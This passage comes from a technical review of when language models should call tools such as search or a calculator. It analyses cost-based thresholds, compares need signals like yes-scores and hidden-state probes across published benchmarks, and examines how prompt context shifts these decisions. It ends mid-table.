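With q = 0.9 and c = 0.05, a call is worthwhile whenever p is below 0.85. At p = 0.80, calling is worth 0.85 and answering alone is worth 0.80. At p = 0.88, the model should answer alone even though it would be right slightly more often with the tool. Xu and colleagues' rule, to call when p is below 1 − α, is the special case where the tool is always right.

The same rule gives a threshold for a score that estimates need. If the score is a calibrated estimate of 1 − p, the chance that the model is wrong without the tool, the system should call the tool when the score exceeds 1 − q + c. The values of q and c in this table are invented.

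| Tool | q | c | Call if p is below | Call if the score is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free calculator | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Good web search | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Search of a patchy archive | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Slow, expensive expert model | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

A developer who tunes the threshold on such a score for accuracy against labels of need will end up with a threshold of about 0.5 for any tool. Accuracy counts an unneeded call and a missed call as equally bad, so it is highest when the system calls the tool whenever need is more likely than not. With the good web search, the system would then skip the search for a query that scores 0.3, and the query's expected value would be 0.70 instead of 0.85.

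Reusing one tool's threshold for another can do more damage. If the developer kept the web search's threshold of 0.15 for the patchy archive, a query with p = 0.80 would trigger a call worth only 0.55. Even if the scores are not calibrated, the developer should use sample queries to choose a new threshold for each tool that maximises the average score minus the cost of calls.

#### When the tool can spoil a right answer

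The table treats q as the same for every query, but a tool's success often depends on whether the model already knew the answer. Let a be the chance that the tool corrects a wrong answer and b the chance that it spoils a right one. Then

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Putting this into q − p > c gives

p < (a − c) / (a + b)

Search improved 44% of GPT-OSS-120B's weak paragraphs and worsened 32% of its good ones. If we use these rates as a and b, search is worthwhile when p is below 0.58 with c = 0, and when p is below 0.51 with c = 0.05. For Llama-3.2-3B on the word problems, a is about 0.01 and b about 0.94, so even with c = 0, a calculator is worthwhile only when p is below about 0.01.

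These are averages, and single queries can differ. If nobody has written about a village choir online, p might be 0.05 and q only 0.08. The model almost certainly needs help, but a search would gain only 0.03, which is less than a search penalty of 0.05.

### Live information and answers that users must check

The cost rule also shows where a fixed label is best. For today's weather, p is close to zero for every model, so testing each model ten times would waste effort. Actions such as booking a table are similar, because a model can't do them without a tool, however much it knows.

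The case for fixed labels is stronger for facts that change, because testing the model can give the wrong answer about whether it needs a tool. A model might name the head of a company correctly ten times out of ten when researchers test it, leading them to label the question "no tool needed". If the company then replaces its head, the model will give the old name just as consistently. A person can label the question as one about live information without knowing when the answer will change.

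Users also need to check some answers, such as the wording of a law or the dose of a medicine. A search can then be worthwhile even if it never changes the answer, because it supplies a source. If v is the value of having that source, the system should call the tool when

q − p + v > c

When p and q are both 0.99 and c is 0.05, the original rule doesn't allow a call, but any v above 0.05 justifies one. Someone has to set v for each kind of query, because it can't be inferred from the model's failures or its scores with the tool. Asai and colleagues made Self-RAG search every time on a task that required citations, which in effect labeled every query in that task as needing a search.

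A developer can combine fixed labels with measurements of the model, using a fixed rule for queries about live data and private records and an estimate of p for calculations and long-settled facts. The reasons that Huang and colleagues recorded for each tool suggest this division.

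## How the signals compare on the same questions

Comparing an accuracy of 74% in one study with an AUROC of 0.95 in another can't show which signal is better, because the studies use different labels, models and prompts. Ranking signals fairly requires testing them on the same queries.

### Three signals on Metatool

Li and colleagues tested three models on the Metatool queries, using a prompt that contained only the instruction and the query. They used some of the queries to fit one threshold for the yes-score and two for the MeCo probe, then measured accuracy on the rest. The table gives the accuracy before fine-tuning, in per cent.

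| Model | First token | Yes-score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58.3 | 62.7 | 74.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 68.8 | 73.7 | 79.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.5 | 73.1 | 74.7 |

For every model, the probe was the most accurate, followed by the first token with a tuned threshold, then the first token without tuning. Tuning the threshold added 4.4 to 4.9 points of accuracy, and the probe added another 1.6 to 11.3. With this prompt, Llama-3-8B's yes-scores peaked in clearly different places for correct and wrong decisions, so a new threshold can reverse a group of decisions that are mostly wrong.

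The test may understate the value of a threshold. Li and colleagues used one wording throughout, "Yes or No" followed by an explanation, because it generally gave the best first-token results. When they reversed the two answers, Llama-3-8B answered yes to almost everything, and a higher threshold might have corrected much of that bias. They did not report yes-scores for the other wordings.

### How much of the gap could be chance

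Li and colleagues do not state how many queries they tested, but nearly all their Metatool percentages match whole numbers of correct answers out of 520, which is half of the benchmark. With 520 queries, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 520), or 2.0 points. If they had tested the first token and the yes-score on separate sets of queries, the standard error of the gap in accuracy would be about 2.8 points, and a gap of 4.4 to 4.9 points would be inconclusive.

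Both signals faced the same queries, however, so only the queries on which one was right and the other wrong matter. Let b be the number that only the better signal got right, and c the number that only the other got right. McNemar's test uses

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If the two signals were equally good, z would fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 only about 5% of the time. b − c can be calculated from the accuracies, but b + c, the number of disagreements, cannot. The table therefore shows, for each gap, the largest number of disagreements at which z would still fall outside that range.

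| Gap | Extra correct decisions | Disagreements tolerated | Most possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-score over first token, Llama-3-8B | 23 | 137 | 411 |
| Yes-score over first token, Llama-3-70B | 25 | 162 | 299 |
| Yes-score over first token, Mistral-7B | 24 | 149 | 304 |
| Probe over yes-score, Llama-3-8B | 59 | 906 | 329 |
| Probe over yes-score, Llama-3-70B | 31 | 250 | 243 |
| Probe over yes-score, Mistral-7B | 8 | 16 | 272 |

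The last column is calculated as if the two signals never both got the same query wrong. Even on that assumption, the probe's lead over the yes-score exceeds sampling error for both Llama models, though only barely for the larger one. For Mistral-7B, the lead is probably within sampling error, because it would exceed it only if the two signals disagreed on 16 or fewer of the 520 queries.

The yes-score's lead over the first token may be within sampling error, depending on how many decisions the new threshold changed. For Llama-3-8B, the lead exceeds sampling error if the threshold changed at most 137 decisions, about a quarter of the total. The three models gained similar amounts, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but they answered the same queries, so they are not independent tests. The calculation also does not account for any luck in choosing the threshold.

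### Retrieval queries

Li and colleagues also tested two models on MeCa's retrieval queries, half about well-known facts and half about recent news.

| Model | First token | Yes-score | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 63 | 75 | 76 |
| Mistral-7B | 84 | 84 | 86 |

The results are all whole percentages, which suggests the test had 100 queries. If so, Llama-3-8B made 12 more correct decisions with the threshold than without it. That gain exceeds sampling error if the threshold changed no more than 37 decisions in total. The other gaps are one or two queries, too small to show that one signal is better than another.

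For this task, a developer with access to token probabilities would have little reason to build a probe, and with Mistral-7B would not even need to set a threshold. The yes-score probably does well here because news and textbook facts differ in subject and wording, which makes the queries easy to tell apart.

### Thresholds on other tasks

MeCa's other tasks show whether the order holds for requests that name tools and for conversations. Li and colleagues kept the Metatool thresholds for the two tasks without named tools and fitted new ones for the other four. Each cell gives the accuracy of the first token, the yes-score and the probe, before fine-tuning and with the short prompt.

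| Task | Thresholds | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request, no tool named | Metatool | 65.0 / 67.0 / 72.0 | 63.0 / 63.0 / 67.0 |
| Single request, one tool | New | 80.3 / 80.7 / 81.3 | 55.7 / 60.0 / 66.0 |
| Single request, list of tools | New | 78.7 / 81.3 / 79.5 | 67.3 / 70.7 / 78.3 |
| Conversation, no tool named | Metatool | 50.0 / 62.0 / 69.0 | 70.0 / 71.0 / 78.5 |
| Conversation, one tool | New | 54.0 / 71.5 / 78.5 | 76.0 / 76.0 / 80.0 |
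| Conversation, list of tools | New | 53.5 / 64.5 / 67.0 | 62.5 / 63.0 / 65.5 |

The probe beat the yes-score in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Many of the gaps are too small to be reliable on their own, since each test seems to have had 100 to 300 queries.

The threshold helped most where the first token's accuracy was close to chance. Half of the conversations in each task need a tool, so guessing would score about 50%, and Llama-3-8B's first token scored 50.0% to 54.0%. Its yes-scores still ranked the conversations well enough for a threshold to add 11 to 17.5 points. The threshold made much less difference to Mistral-7B, whose first token was more accurate on all three conversation tasks.

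On the two tasks that kept the Metatool thresholds, the yes-score was 12 points more accurate than the first token in one case and 0 to 2 points more accurate in the other three. This shows only that the old thresholds were at least as good as 0.5. To measure how much accuracy was lost by reusing them, Li and colleagues would have had to fit thresholds on the new tasks as well and compare the results.

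The transfer was also fairly easy, because the prompt and the meaning of the labels stayed the same. Wang, Wei and Ling's thresholds on draft uncertainty lost 5 to 15 points when moved between sets of factual questions that differed in how often retrieval helped.

### Four signals controlling the same model

Sun and colleagues compared four signals by letting each one choose the opening sentence in Probe and Prefill, with Qwen3-4B on the 2,250 single-step tasks of When2Tool. Replies to tasks that scored below a cutoff began with the promise to answer directly, and the others with the promise to use a tool. The four scores were:

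- **Yes/no question:** the model says whether it can solve the task without tools, and the score is P(No) / (P(Yes) + P(No)). This is the yes-score with the question reversed.
- **Stated confidence:** the model gives its confidence in answering without tools as a number c from 0 to 100, and the score is 1 − c/100.
- **Call-token probability:** the score is the probability that the reply to the task begins with a tool call.
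- **Probe:** the score comes from the hidden states at the end of the prompt.

Each table cell gives accuracy in per cent, then the average number of calls per task. The cutoff rises from top to bottom, so more replies in the lower rows begin with the promise to answer directly.

| Cutoff | Yes/no question | Stated confidence | Call-token probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88.6 / 0.949 | 89.5 / 1.025 | 86.7 / 0.936 | 91.1 / 0.985 |
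| 0.3 | 87.1 / 0.757 | 89.5 / 1.025 | 85.6 / 0.760 | 90.4 / 0.759 |
| 0.5 | 85.5 / 0.620 | 89.5 / 1.025 | 82.9 / 0.597 | 88.5 / 0.582 |
| 0.7 | 81.4 / 0.497 | 82.4 / 0.519 | 78.4 / 0.449 | 84.8 / 0.456 |
| 0.9 | 77.5 / 0.361 | 78.2 / 0.356 | 75.2 / 0.324 | 74.7 / 0.292 |

A fair comparison of the signals uses settings with similar numbers of calls. At about 0.76 calls per task, the probe reached 90.4%, the yes/no question 87.1% and the call-token probability 85.6%. By default, the model scored 89.2% with 0.941 calls per task. All three signals therefore cut calls by about a fifth, but only the probe raised the score, by 1.2 points, while the yes/no question lowered it by 2.1 points.

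The probe beat the yes/no question by 3.3 points, or about 74 tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, since its standard error would be only about 0.9 points even if the two systems had faced different tasks. The yes/no question's 1.5-point lead over the call-token probability is less certain, although the question stayed ahead at other similar numbers of calls.

A system can reach a point between two cells by randomly choosing which of the two cutoffs to apply to each task. At 0.50 calls per task, this would give about 86% for the probe, 82% for stated confidence, 81% for the yes/no question and 80% for the call-token probability. At 0.36 calls, all four would be between 76% and 79%. With so few calls, every system has to skip many tasks that need a tool, and ranking the rest better can't make up for that.

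Stated confidence gave identical results at the three lowest cutoffs because the model repeated the same number for many tasks, and no cutoff can separate tasks with equal scores. The model made 1.025 calls per task at these cutoffs, which suggests that nearly every reply began with the promise to use a tool. A developer who wanted 0.76 calls per task could reach that average only by choosing at random among the tied tasks or between cutoffs. Accuracy would then be about 86%, close to that of the call-token probability at the same number of calls.

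The cutoffs are not comparable because 0.3 is a predicted probability of failure for the probe, while for the other signals it is a quantile, the score that 30% of the evaluated tasks fall below. A developer would have to estimate that score from earlier queries, and the number of calls would change if new queries differed from those. But calculating the quantiles required no correct answers, so they set how many calls the system made without improving its choice of tasks.

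The probe's more important advantage was that it learned from 900 tasks with labels showing where Qwen3-4B had failed, while the other signals used no labels. The tasks come from 15 environments, and the model may lean towards "No" in one and "Yes" in another. A probe that recognises the type of task can correct for this, which a single cutoff can't do. Fitting a separate cutoff for each environment on the same 900 tasks would show how much of the 3.3 points this explains.

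### Yes/no answers against a model's own failures

When2Tool measures final answers, which depend on both when the model calls its tools and how well it uses them. Cheng and colleagues tested the decision itself by asking four models whether they needed a tool and comparing the yes/no answers with labels based on each model's own failures.

The table gives the MCC. The "calls" columns come from Cheng and colleagues' counts of needed and unneeded calls when the models worked on the same queries without first being asked whether a call was needed.

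| Model | Arithmetic, yes/no | Arithmetic, calls | TruthfulQA, yes/no | TruthfulQA, calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.15 | undefined | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.23 | −0.07 | −0.04 | 0.10 |

All of these values are below 0.3, which Cheng and colleagues treat as the start of moderate performance. Neither the models' tool calls nor their yes/no answers are consistently better. Llama-3.2-3B's calls on arithmetic were worse than random, because it used the calculator on 31% of the problems it could solve reliably and only 25% of those it could not. Its yes/no answers on the same problems had an MCC of 0.23.

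Probes matched the same labels better than the yes/no answers did, especially on arithmetic. The difference between arithmetic and TruthfulQA also appeared in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, for which Cheng and colleagues trained probes at 400 combinations of layer and token position. On arithmetic, 345 of them reached an MCC of 0.4, compared with 158 on TruthfulQA. Unlike the yes/no answers, the probes learned from labelled examples.

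#### What the yes/no answers leave untested

Cheng and colleagues recorded only the models' answers, not their yes-scores, so their results show how the first-token method performs but not how well a tuned yes-score would do. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" all 817 times. Suppose its yes-score was 0.30 for every question that needed a search and 0.10 for every other question. It would still answer "no" each time, but a threshold of 0.2 would make every decision correct. If every question scored 0.10, it would also answer "no" each time, but no threshold would help.

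A model can also have a low MCC even when its logit differences rank the queries fairly well. Suppose that half of the queries need a tool, and that the logit differences d for the two halves follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation and means one standard deviation apart. The AUROC is then 0.76. With the cutoff halfway between the means, the model answers yes to 69% of the queries that need a tool and 31% of the others, which gives an MCC of 0.38. If the model is so biased towards "no" that it answers yes to only 2% of the queries that don't need a tool, it answers yes to only 15% of those that do. The MCC then falls to 0.23, equal to the best yes/no results in the table, but the AUROC is still 0.76.

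The result on When2Tool partly fills this gap by showing that Qwen3-4B's normalised yes/no probabilities can guide tool calls with some success, but less well than a probe. Neither study reports the AUROC of the yes-score against each model's own failures, which would settle the question more directly.

### Trained estimators and the models' own reports

Wu and colleagues compared models' self-reports of whether they needed a tool with predictions from trained classifiers. Each classifier is a small neural network that reads the final-layer hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The researchers trained it on labels showing whether the model fell short without the tool, then tested it on queries outside the training data. The classifiers were more accurate than the self-reports for most models, and the improvement was largest for smaller models.

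An estimator trained on a model's hidden states doesn't always give a useful signal. Across six open models, the estimators' AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.80 for descriptions of people, places and things, and from 0.54 to 0.67 for factual questions from real users. For short factual questions, it ranged from 0.50 (no better than guessing) for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct.

Wu and colleagues also used the estimators to choose which queries got a web search when the system could search for at most 40% of them. They compared this with the models' own search calls, cut off once the budget ran out. The table gives the average accuracy score for the descriptions. The "random" column is calculated from the scores with no searches and with a search for every query, because searching for a random 40% of queries would on average achieve 40% of the gain.

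| Model | Estimator's AUROC | Random | Model's own calls | Estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

The estimator beat random searching for every model except Mistral-Small, for which it could hardly rank the queries. The estimator's apparent gain of 0.05 over Mistral-Small's own calls arose because Mistral-Small never searched, so any searching would have helped.

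The models' own calls are a weak baseline in this test. Qwen3-30B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 3 27B tried to search for at least 92% of the queries, so they used up the 40% search budget on whichever queries came first. This is close to choosing queries at random, and their scores are close to those of random selection. GPT-OSS-120B searched for only 30% of the queries and still matched the estimator, which used the full 40%. A stronger test would rank the queries by yes-score or call-token probability and search for the top 40%.

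Accurately estimating when a model needs a tool can also lower its score if using the tool makes its answers worse. On word problems with large numbers, Mistral-Small scored 0.52 without a calculator and 0.28 when forced to use one. With the same 40% limit, the estimator triggered enough calculator calls to lower the score to 0.43. When the model decided for itself, it rarely used the calculator and scored 0.51.

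#### A text classifier on the same labels

Wu and colleagues also trained a separate language model, T5-large, to predict from the text of a query whether it needs a search, following an earlier method called Adaptive-RAG. For GPT-OSS-120B, this text classifier triggered 348 searches on the 500 descriptions and the score was 0.71, about what the same number of random searches would give. The hidden-state estimator triggered 351 searches and the score was 0.78.

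This is a useful test of whether hidden states show more than surface difficulty, because the queries all asked for a paragraph in the same words and differed only in the subject's name. Length and phrasing therefore gave few clues, and the estimator probably picked up how familiar the name was to the model. However, T5-large had only a few hundred examples to learn from, and a text classifier with data on each subject's popularity might have done better.

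#### Three ways of asking about need

Wu and colleagues found that the models' own reports were also highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt on all three web-search tasks. In one prompt, they told the model that it could call for help from a tool and requested a structured true-or-false reply. In the other two, they asked "Do you need help to answer the question?" and "Do you know the answer to the question?" None of the prompts described the search engine or calculator that the model would later have. The mismatch between the reports and actual need remained with all three prompts.

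Part of this sensitivity could come from a bias towards one word. Answering "yes" to the second prompt means that the model needs help, but answering "yes" to the third means that it doesn't. A model that favours "yes" would therefore report more need when asked about help than when asked about knowledge.

With token probabilities, a developer could combine the two questions to remove such a lean. Let n be the part of the logit difference that reflects need, and k the lean towards "yes" on that query. If both are equally strong in the two prompts, then

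d(help) = n + k and d(know) = −n + k

Half the difference, (d(help) − d(know)) / 2, is n. Unlike a single threshold, this calculation would also work when the lean varies from query to query. It would require asking two questions per query instead of one, and it would fail if the lean also depended on how the questions were worded. Wu and colleagues did not test it.

### Obvious requests and a model's limits

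The yes-score did better on recent news and textbook facts than the plain yes/no answers did on arithmetic and TruthfulQA. This may be because a model's answer to "do you need a tool?" depends mostly on the kind of request and only slightly on whether the model would fail without one. A model can do well on fixed-label benchmarks by recognizing the kind of request, but when the labels are based on its own failures within one kind of task, it has to predict those failures.

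An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that d is the sum of three parts. The first is +2 if the request looks like a job for a tool and −2 otherwise. The second is +0.3 if the model would get the request wrong and −0.3 if it would answer correctly. The third is random, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

In a benchmark of obvious cases, the queries that look like they need a tool are exactly the ones the model would fail without one. The average value of d is 2.3 for these queries and −2.3 for the others, and the first token is right 99% of the time. Almost all of the signal comes from the type of request, although the first token seems to reflect the model's limits.

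Now suppose that every query is a multiplication, half of which the model would get wrong. All of them look like jobs for a calculator, so d averages 2.3 for the problems it would get wrong and 1.7 for those it would get right. The first token is "Yes" for nearly every problem and is right only 52% of the time. The best threshold, d = 2, removes the lean toward "Yes" but raises accuracy only to 62%, because the two groups overlap too much to separate well.

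On Metatool, where most cases should be obvious, the models' yes-scores were right only 63% to 74% of the time before fine-tuning. Training on labelled examples raised first-token accuracy to between 78% and 86%, so some of the original errors may have occurred because the models were unfamiliar with the labelling rule rather than because they failed to recognise their limits.

Near a model's limits, the other signals lose accuracy too. Sun and colleagues' probes were least accurate at ranking tasks of medium difficulty, perhaps partly because the labels were noisy. The team labelled each task from a single attempt, so the label is random when a model solves the task half the time.

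## How supplied context changes the decision

Most of the comparisons so far used a prompt that held little more than an instruction and the query. Real prompts usually contain more, and researchers use the word "context" for at least four kinds of added text:

- reasons for using tools, with worked examples of queries that do and don't need one
- descriptions of the available tools
- the earlier turns of a conversation
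- passages that a search has already returned

A passage can remove the need for a search by supplying the answer, and a tool description shows what a call could achieve. Earlier turns can do either, or change what the user's last message means. Reasons and examples only show the model how to judge whether it needs a tool or a search. In Li and colleagues' comparison of prompts "with context" and "without context", "context" means only these reasons and examples.

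### Reasons and examples on Metatool

The longer prompt lists Metatool's four reasons for needing a tool, starting with live or outside data. It then gives five example queries, each answered "Yes" or "No". The table shows accuracy on Metatool before fine-tuning, first with the short prompt and then with the longer one.

| Model | First token | Tuned threshold | MeCo probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 58.3 → 61.9 | 62.7 → 63.5 | 74.0 → 65.0 |
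| Llama-3-70B | 68.8 → 84.6 | 73.7 → 84.8 | 79.6 → 85.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 68.5 → 69.0 | 73.1 → 71.2 | 74.7 → 75.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 61.3 → 84.4 | no access | no access |

The two large models gained 16 and 23 percentage points on the first token, while the small ones gained little. For example, Mistral-7B got three more queries right if the test had 520, as the percentages suggest.

The large gains probably came from learning how the benchmark defines need, since the benchmark's makers supplied the reasons. GPT-4-turbo could do as much without tools under either prompt, so its 23-point gain is less likely to have come from a better understanding of its own limits.

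Llama-3-70B did better with the longer prompt than with fine-tuning. Its first-token accuracy was 84.6% with the longer prompt and no fine-tuning, compared with 77.7% with the short prompt after fine-tuning on 4,000 examples. Llama-3-8B did better with fine-tuning, reaching 80.8%, compared with 61.9% from the longer prompt alone. The small model could learn the benchmark's rule through fine-tuning, but not from a description and five examples. Li and colleagues did not test the reasons and the examples separately, so we can't tell from their results which of the two helped the large models.

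The longer prompt lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B's probe by 9 points. Li and colleagues built the probe from prompts without reasons or examples, and note that longer instructions may weaken the signal it detects. A developer who already has a probe for this model would do better with the short prompt.

### Why a threshold adds less

With the short prompt, choosing a threshold raised accuracy by 4.4 to 4.9 percentage points over using the first token as the answer. With the longer prompt, the gain was 0.2 to 2.2 points, or 1 to 11 of the 520 queries.

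Li and colleagues plotted the yes-scores of correct and wrong decisions and found that the two groups overlapped with the longer prompt but peaked in different places with the short one. They conclude that a model is better calibrated when it has to rely on its internal beliefs. The plots cover only Llama-3-8B, before and after fine-tuning, on the queries used to fit the thresholds.

The accuracies in the table don't support extending this conclusion to other models. If reasons and examples made yes-scores less informative in general, accuracy with tuned thresholds would fall with the longer prompt. It fell 1.9 points for Mistral-7B, but rose 0.8 points for Llama-3-8B and 11.1 points for Llama-3-70B.

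A threshold can add little for two reasons. The scores for needed and unneeded calls may overlap so much that no threshold works well, which fits Llama-3-8B's 63.5%. Or the scores may separate the two groups well and already fall on the right side of 0.5, which fits Llama-3-70B's 84.8%. Because the gain is small in both cases, a developer can tell them apart only by the accuracy at the best threshold or the AUROC.

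### When the prompt also describes a tool

The same reasons and examples made performance worse when the request came with a named tool. The table shows how the longer prompt affected results on the six tasks of MeCa, the benchmark Li and colleagues created, again before fine-tuning.

| Task | Llama-3-8B, first token | Llama-3-8B, threshold | Mistral-7B, first token | Mistral-7B, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
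| Single request, no tool named | 65.0 → 70.0 | 67.0 → 74.0 | 63.0 → 54.0 | 63.0 → 54.0 |
| Single request, one tool | 80.3 → 62.3 | 80.7 → 78.0 | 55.7 → 42.3 | 60.0 → 45.0 |
| Single request, list of tools | 78.7 → 54.3 | 81.3 → 66.0 | 67.3 → 55.7 | 70.7 → 56.7 |
| Conversation, no tool named | 50.0 → 66.0 | 62.0 → 66.0 | 70.0 → 60.5 | 71.0 → 66.5 |
| Conversation, one tool | 54.0 → 70.5 | 71.5 → 72.0 | 76.0 → 73.5 | 76.0 → 73.0 |
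| Conversation, list of tools | 53.5 → 60.5 | 64.5 → 62.0 | 62.5 → 73.0 | 63.0 → 73.5 |

Llama-3-8B's first-token accuracy fell by 18 points with one tool named and by 24.4 with a list of tools. This is probably because the longer prompt teaches the model Metatool's rule of answering "yes" whenever a request needs outside help. That answer is wrong when the supplied tools are irrelevant. Each task's test has 100 requests with a relevant tool, 100 with an irrelevant one and 100 that need no tool, so a model that followed the rule perfectly would score 66.7%, not far from Llama-3-8B's 62.3%.

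A new threshold brought the one-tool result back to 78.0%. Correcting for too many "yes" answers doesn't fully explain this, because answering "no" to everything would score only 66.7%. Llama-3-8B's yes-scores must have been lower for many requests with an irrelevant tool than for those with a relevant one, even though both often exceeded 0.5. The tool's description therefore moved the score in the right direction, but this wasn't visible in the first token. With a list of tools, the new threshold recovered only about half of the loss.

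Mistral-7B's tuned result of 45.0% is puzzling. A threshold of 1 would make every answer "no" and score 66.7%, so a full search over thresholds should have found one that scored at least that much. Li and colleagues describe the method as changing decisions whose scores are near 0.5, and they may have searched only that region. If so, a threshold outside it could give Mistral-7B a higher result than the table shows. The MeCo probe scored 66.7% on this task with the longer prompt, the same as always answering "no".

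After fine-tuning on tool decisions, the longer prompt still lowered Llama-3-8B's first-token accuracy, from 61.0% to 53.3% with one tool and from 68.7% to 59.0% with a list of tools.

How the developer words a tool's entry may matter too. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) divides an entry into the name of the server that offers the tool, the tool's own name, its description, and the inputs it accepts. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting models to tools.) The experiment offers a model two, three or five tools, switches one part of an entry at a time between two versions, and separates the effect of that change from the effect of the tool's position in the list. It tests which tool the model chooses, but adding the option of answering directly would let the same design test whether the model calls a tool at all. The MeCa tasks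 can't provide that test because they change the queries and the labels along with the tools.

### Earlier turns of a conversation

The longer prompt helped Llama-3-8B most on the three conversation tasks, where it raised first-token accuracy by 7 to 16.5 points. Most of that gain disappears when both prompts have a tuned threshold, with differences of 4.0, 0.5 and −2.5 points. The reasons and examples in the longer prompt mainly corrected the model's bias toward one answer, which a tuned threshold could also do. Mistral-7B showed no clear pattern, losing accuracy on two of the conversation tasks and gaining 10.5 points on the third.

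These figures show how reasons and examples affect decisions within a conversation, but not how earlier turns affect them, because MeCa's single requests and its conversations are different queries. Earlier turns could create the need for a tool or remove it. "What about tomorrow?" requires a weather service only if the user has just asked about the weather, while a question about a company's sales needs no search if the user has already pasted in the annual report. Measuring the effect of earlier turns would require testing the same last message with and without them.

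In longer tasks, the earlier text also contains the model's own calls and their results, including bad ones. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how well models' stated confidence predicted the outcome of tasks with up to 50 steps. Across four models, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Pooling all the steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

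Accurate confidence in each step of a task does not guarantee accurate confidence in the whole. Suppose a task has two steps, each with a 0.8 chance of success. If their errors are independent, both steps succeed 64% of the time. If the second step fails exactly when the first does, because it builds on the first result, both succeed 80% of the time. The confidence in each step is correct in both cases. A system that decides one call at a time, such as one using the yes-score, therefore lacks information it needs to judge whether another search will make the whole task succeed.

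### A doubtful label among the examples

In the prompt that Li and colleagues print, the last of the five example queries appears to have the wrong answer. The query is "How's the weather in London right now?" and its answer is "No". The queries about an opinion piece and a school lunch menu also have the answer "No". The other two, which ask about security holes in the user's website and for a summary of a talk on YouTube, have the answer "Yes".

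The label contradicts both the first of the four reasons, given a few lines earlier in the same prompt, and Metatool's own labelling rule for live information. Li and colleagues say they took the examples from Metatool unchanged, so the error may have originated there.

A wrong label in an example can make the model more likely to answer "no" to everything. Three of the five example answers here are "No", including the mislabeled London one, which is closest to the user's query. Correcting it would make three of the five "Yes". A wrong label can also teach the model something false about a particular kind of request, in this case that requests for live information need no tool.

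Adjusting the threshold can correct the first effect but not the second, because it can't change how the queries rank. If the wrong label lowers the yes-score of a query about today's weather below that of a request for a joke, any threshold low enough to trigger a call for the weather query also triggers one for the joke.

The label's effect on the results is unknown. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4-turbo reached about 84% with the longer prompt, so the label can't have hurt them much. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B gained little, and they might have gained more with a correct example, or they may have been poor at using the reasons. Rerunning the test with the London label changed to "Yes" would separate these explanations and take little effort.

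#### The example answer "C"

A single example can also have a very strong effect on the first token. In the survey experiments of *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues gave models an example to show the reply format. It contained only the placeholders "Question 1" and "Option 1" to "Option 3", followed by "Answer: C", so the models could learn nothing from it about which answer to prefer.

With this example in the prompt, Llama-2-70B's most probable answer letter was C on about 85% of the survey questions, compared with 32.1% when the prompt instead told the model to start with a single letter. Wang and colleagues asked each question ten times with the options in different orders, so a preference for the content of the third option can't explain the result. When they changed the example to "Answer: A/B/C", the choices moved towards A and B.

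The finished replies were less affected. Wang and colleagues measured consistency by the entropy of a model's answers over the ten orders, where 0 means it chose the same content every time. The entropy of the first token rose from 0.54 with the plain instruction to 1.25 with the example, while that of the finished replies rose from 0.52 to 0.71. The model often gave its highest probability to "C" and then wrote a reply that chose something else.

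The effect on "Yes" and "No" is probably smaller, because these words, unlike option letters, have meanings of their own, and because five examples with mixed answers bias the model less than a single example does. The experiment also used Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023, so newer models may behave differently. Still, the result gives developers a reason to balance the answers in their examples, vary their order, and choose the threshold only after the examples are final.

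### Retrieved passages and predicted knowledge

After a search returns text, the system has to decide whether the model can answer or should search again. A useful signal of the need to search would fall if the text contains the answer, but not otherwise.

P(IK), the trained estimate of whether a model will answer correctly, tends to rise when the model is given a relevant article. Kadavath and colleagues asked a 52-billion-parameter model which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and its P(IK) was 18%. When they put the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, P(IK) rose to 78%. On trivia questions, adding the relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them. The researchers had trained P(IK) only on questions without articles, so it generalized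 to questions with them.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested whether misleading text would raise P(IK). They gave the model school maths problems with three kinds of hint. Good hints, which came from correct solutions, raised P(IK) the most. Bad hints, which came from the model's own attempts that had ended in a wrong answer, raised it less. Hints written for a different problem lowered it. Relevant but wrong text therefore misled the estimate more than irrelevant text did, and it is the greater danger for a search system because search engines select pages for their relevance.

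These results concern a base model with a trained output, and they may not extend to the probability of "Yes" in a chat model.

### Giving up with and without documents

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, asked chat models to judge whether they could answer a question or should give up, and in a separate prompt asked them to answer it. They repeated both steps with documents from a keyword search, documents from a search by meaning, and documents that ChatGPT wrote from memory. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of Natural Questions questions on which the model gave up, then the percentage it answered correctly.

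| Documents | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
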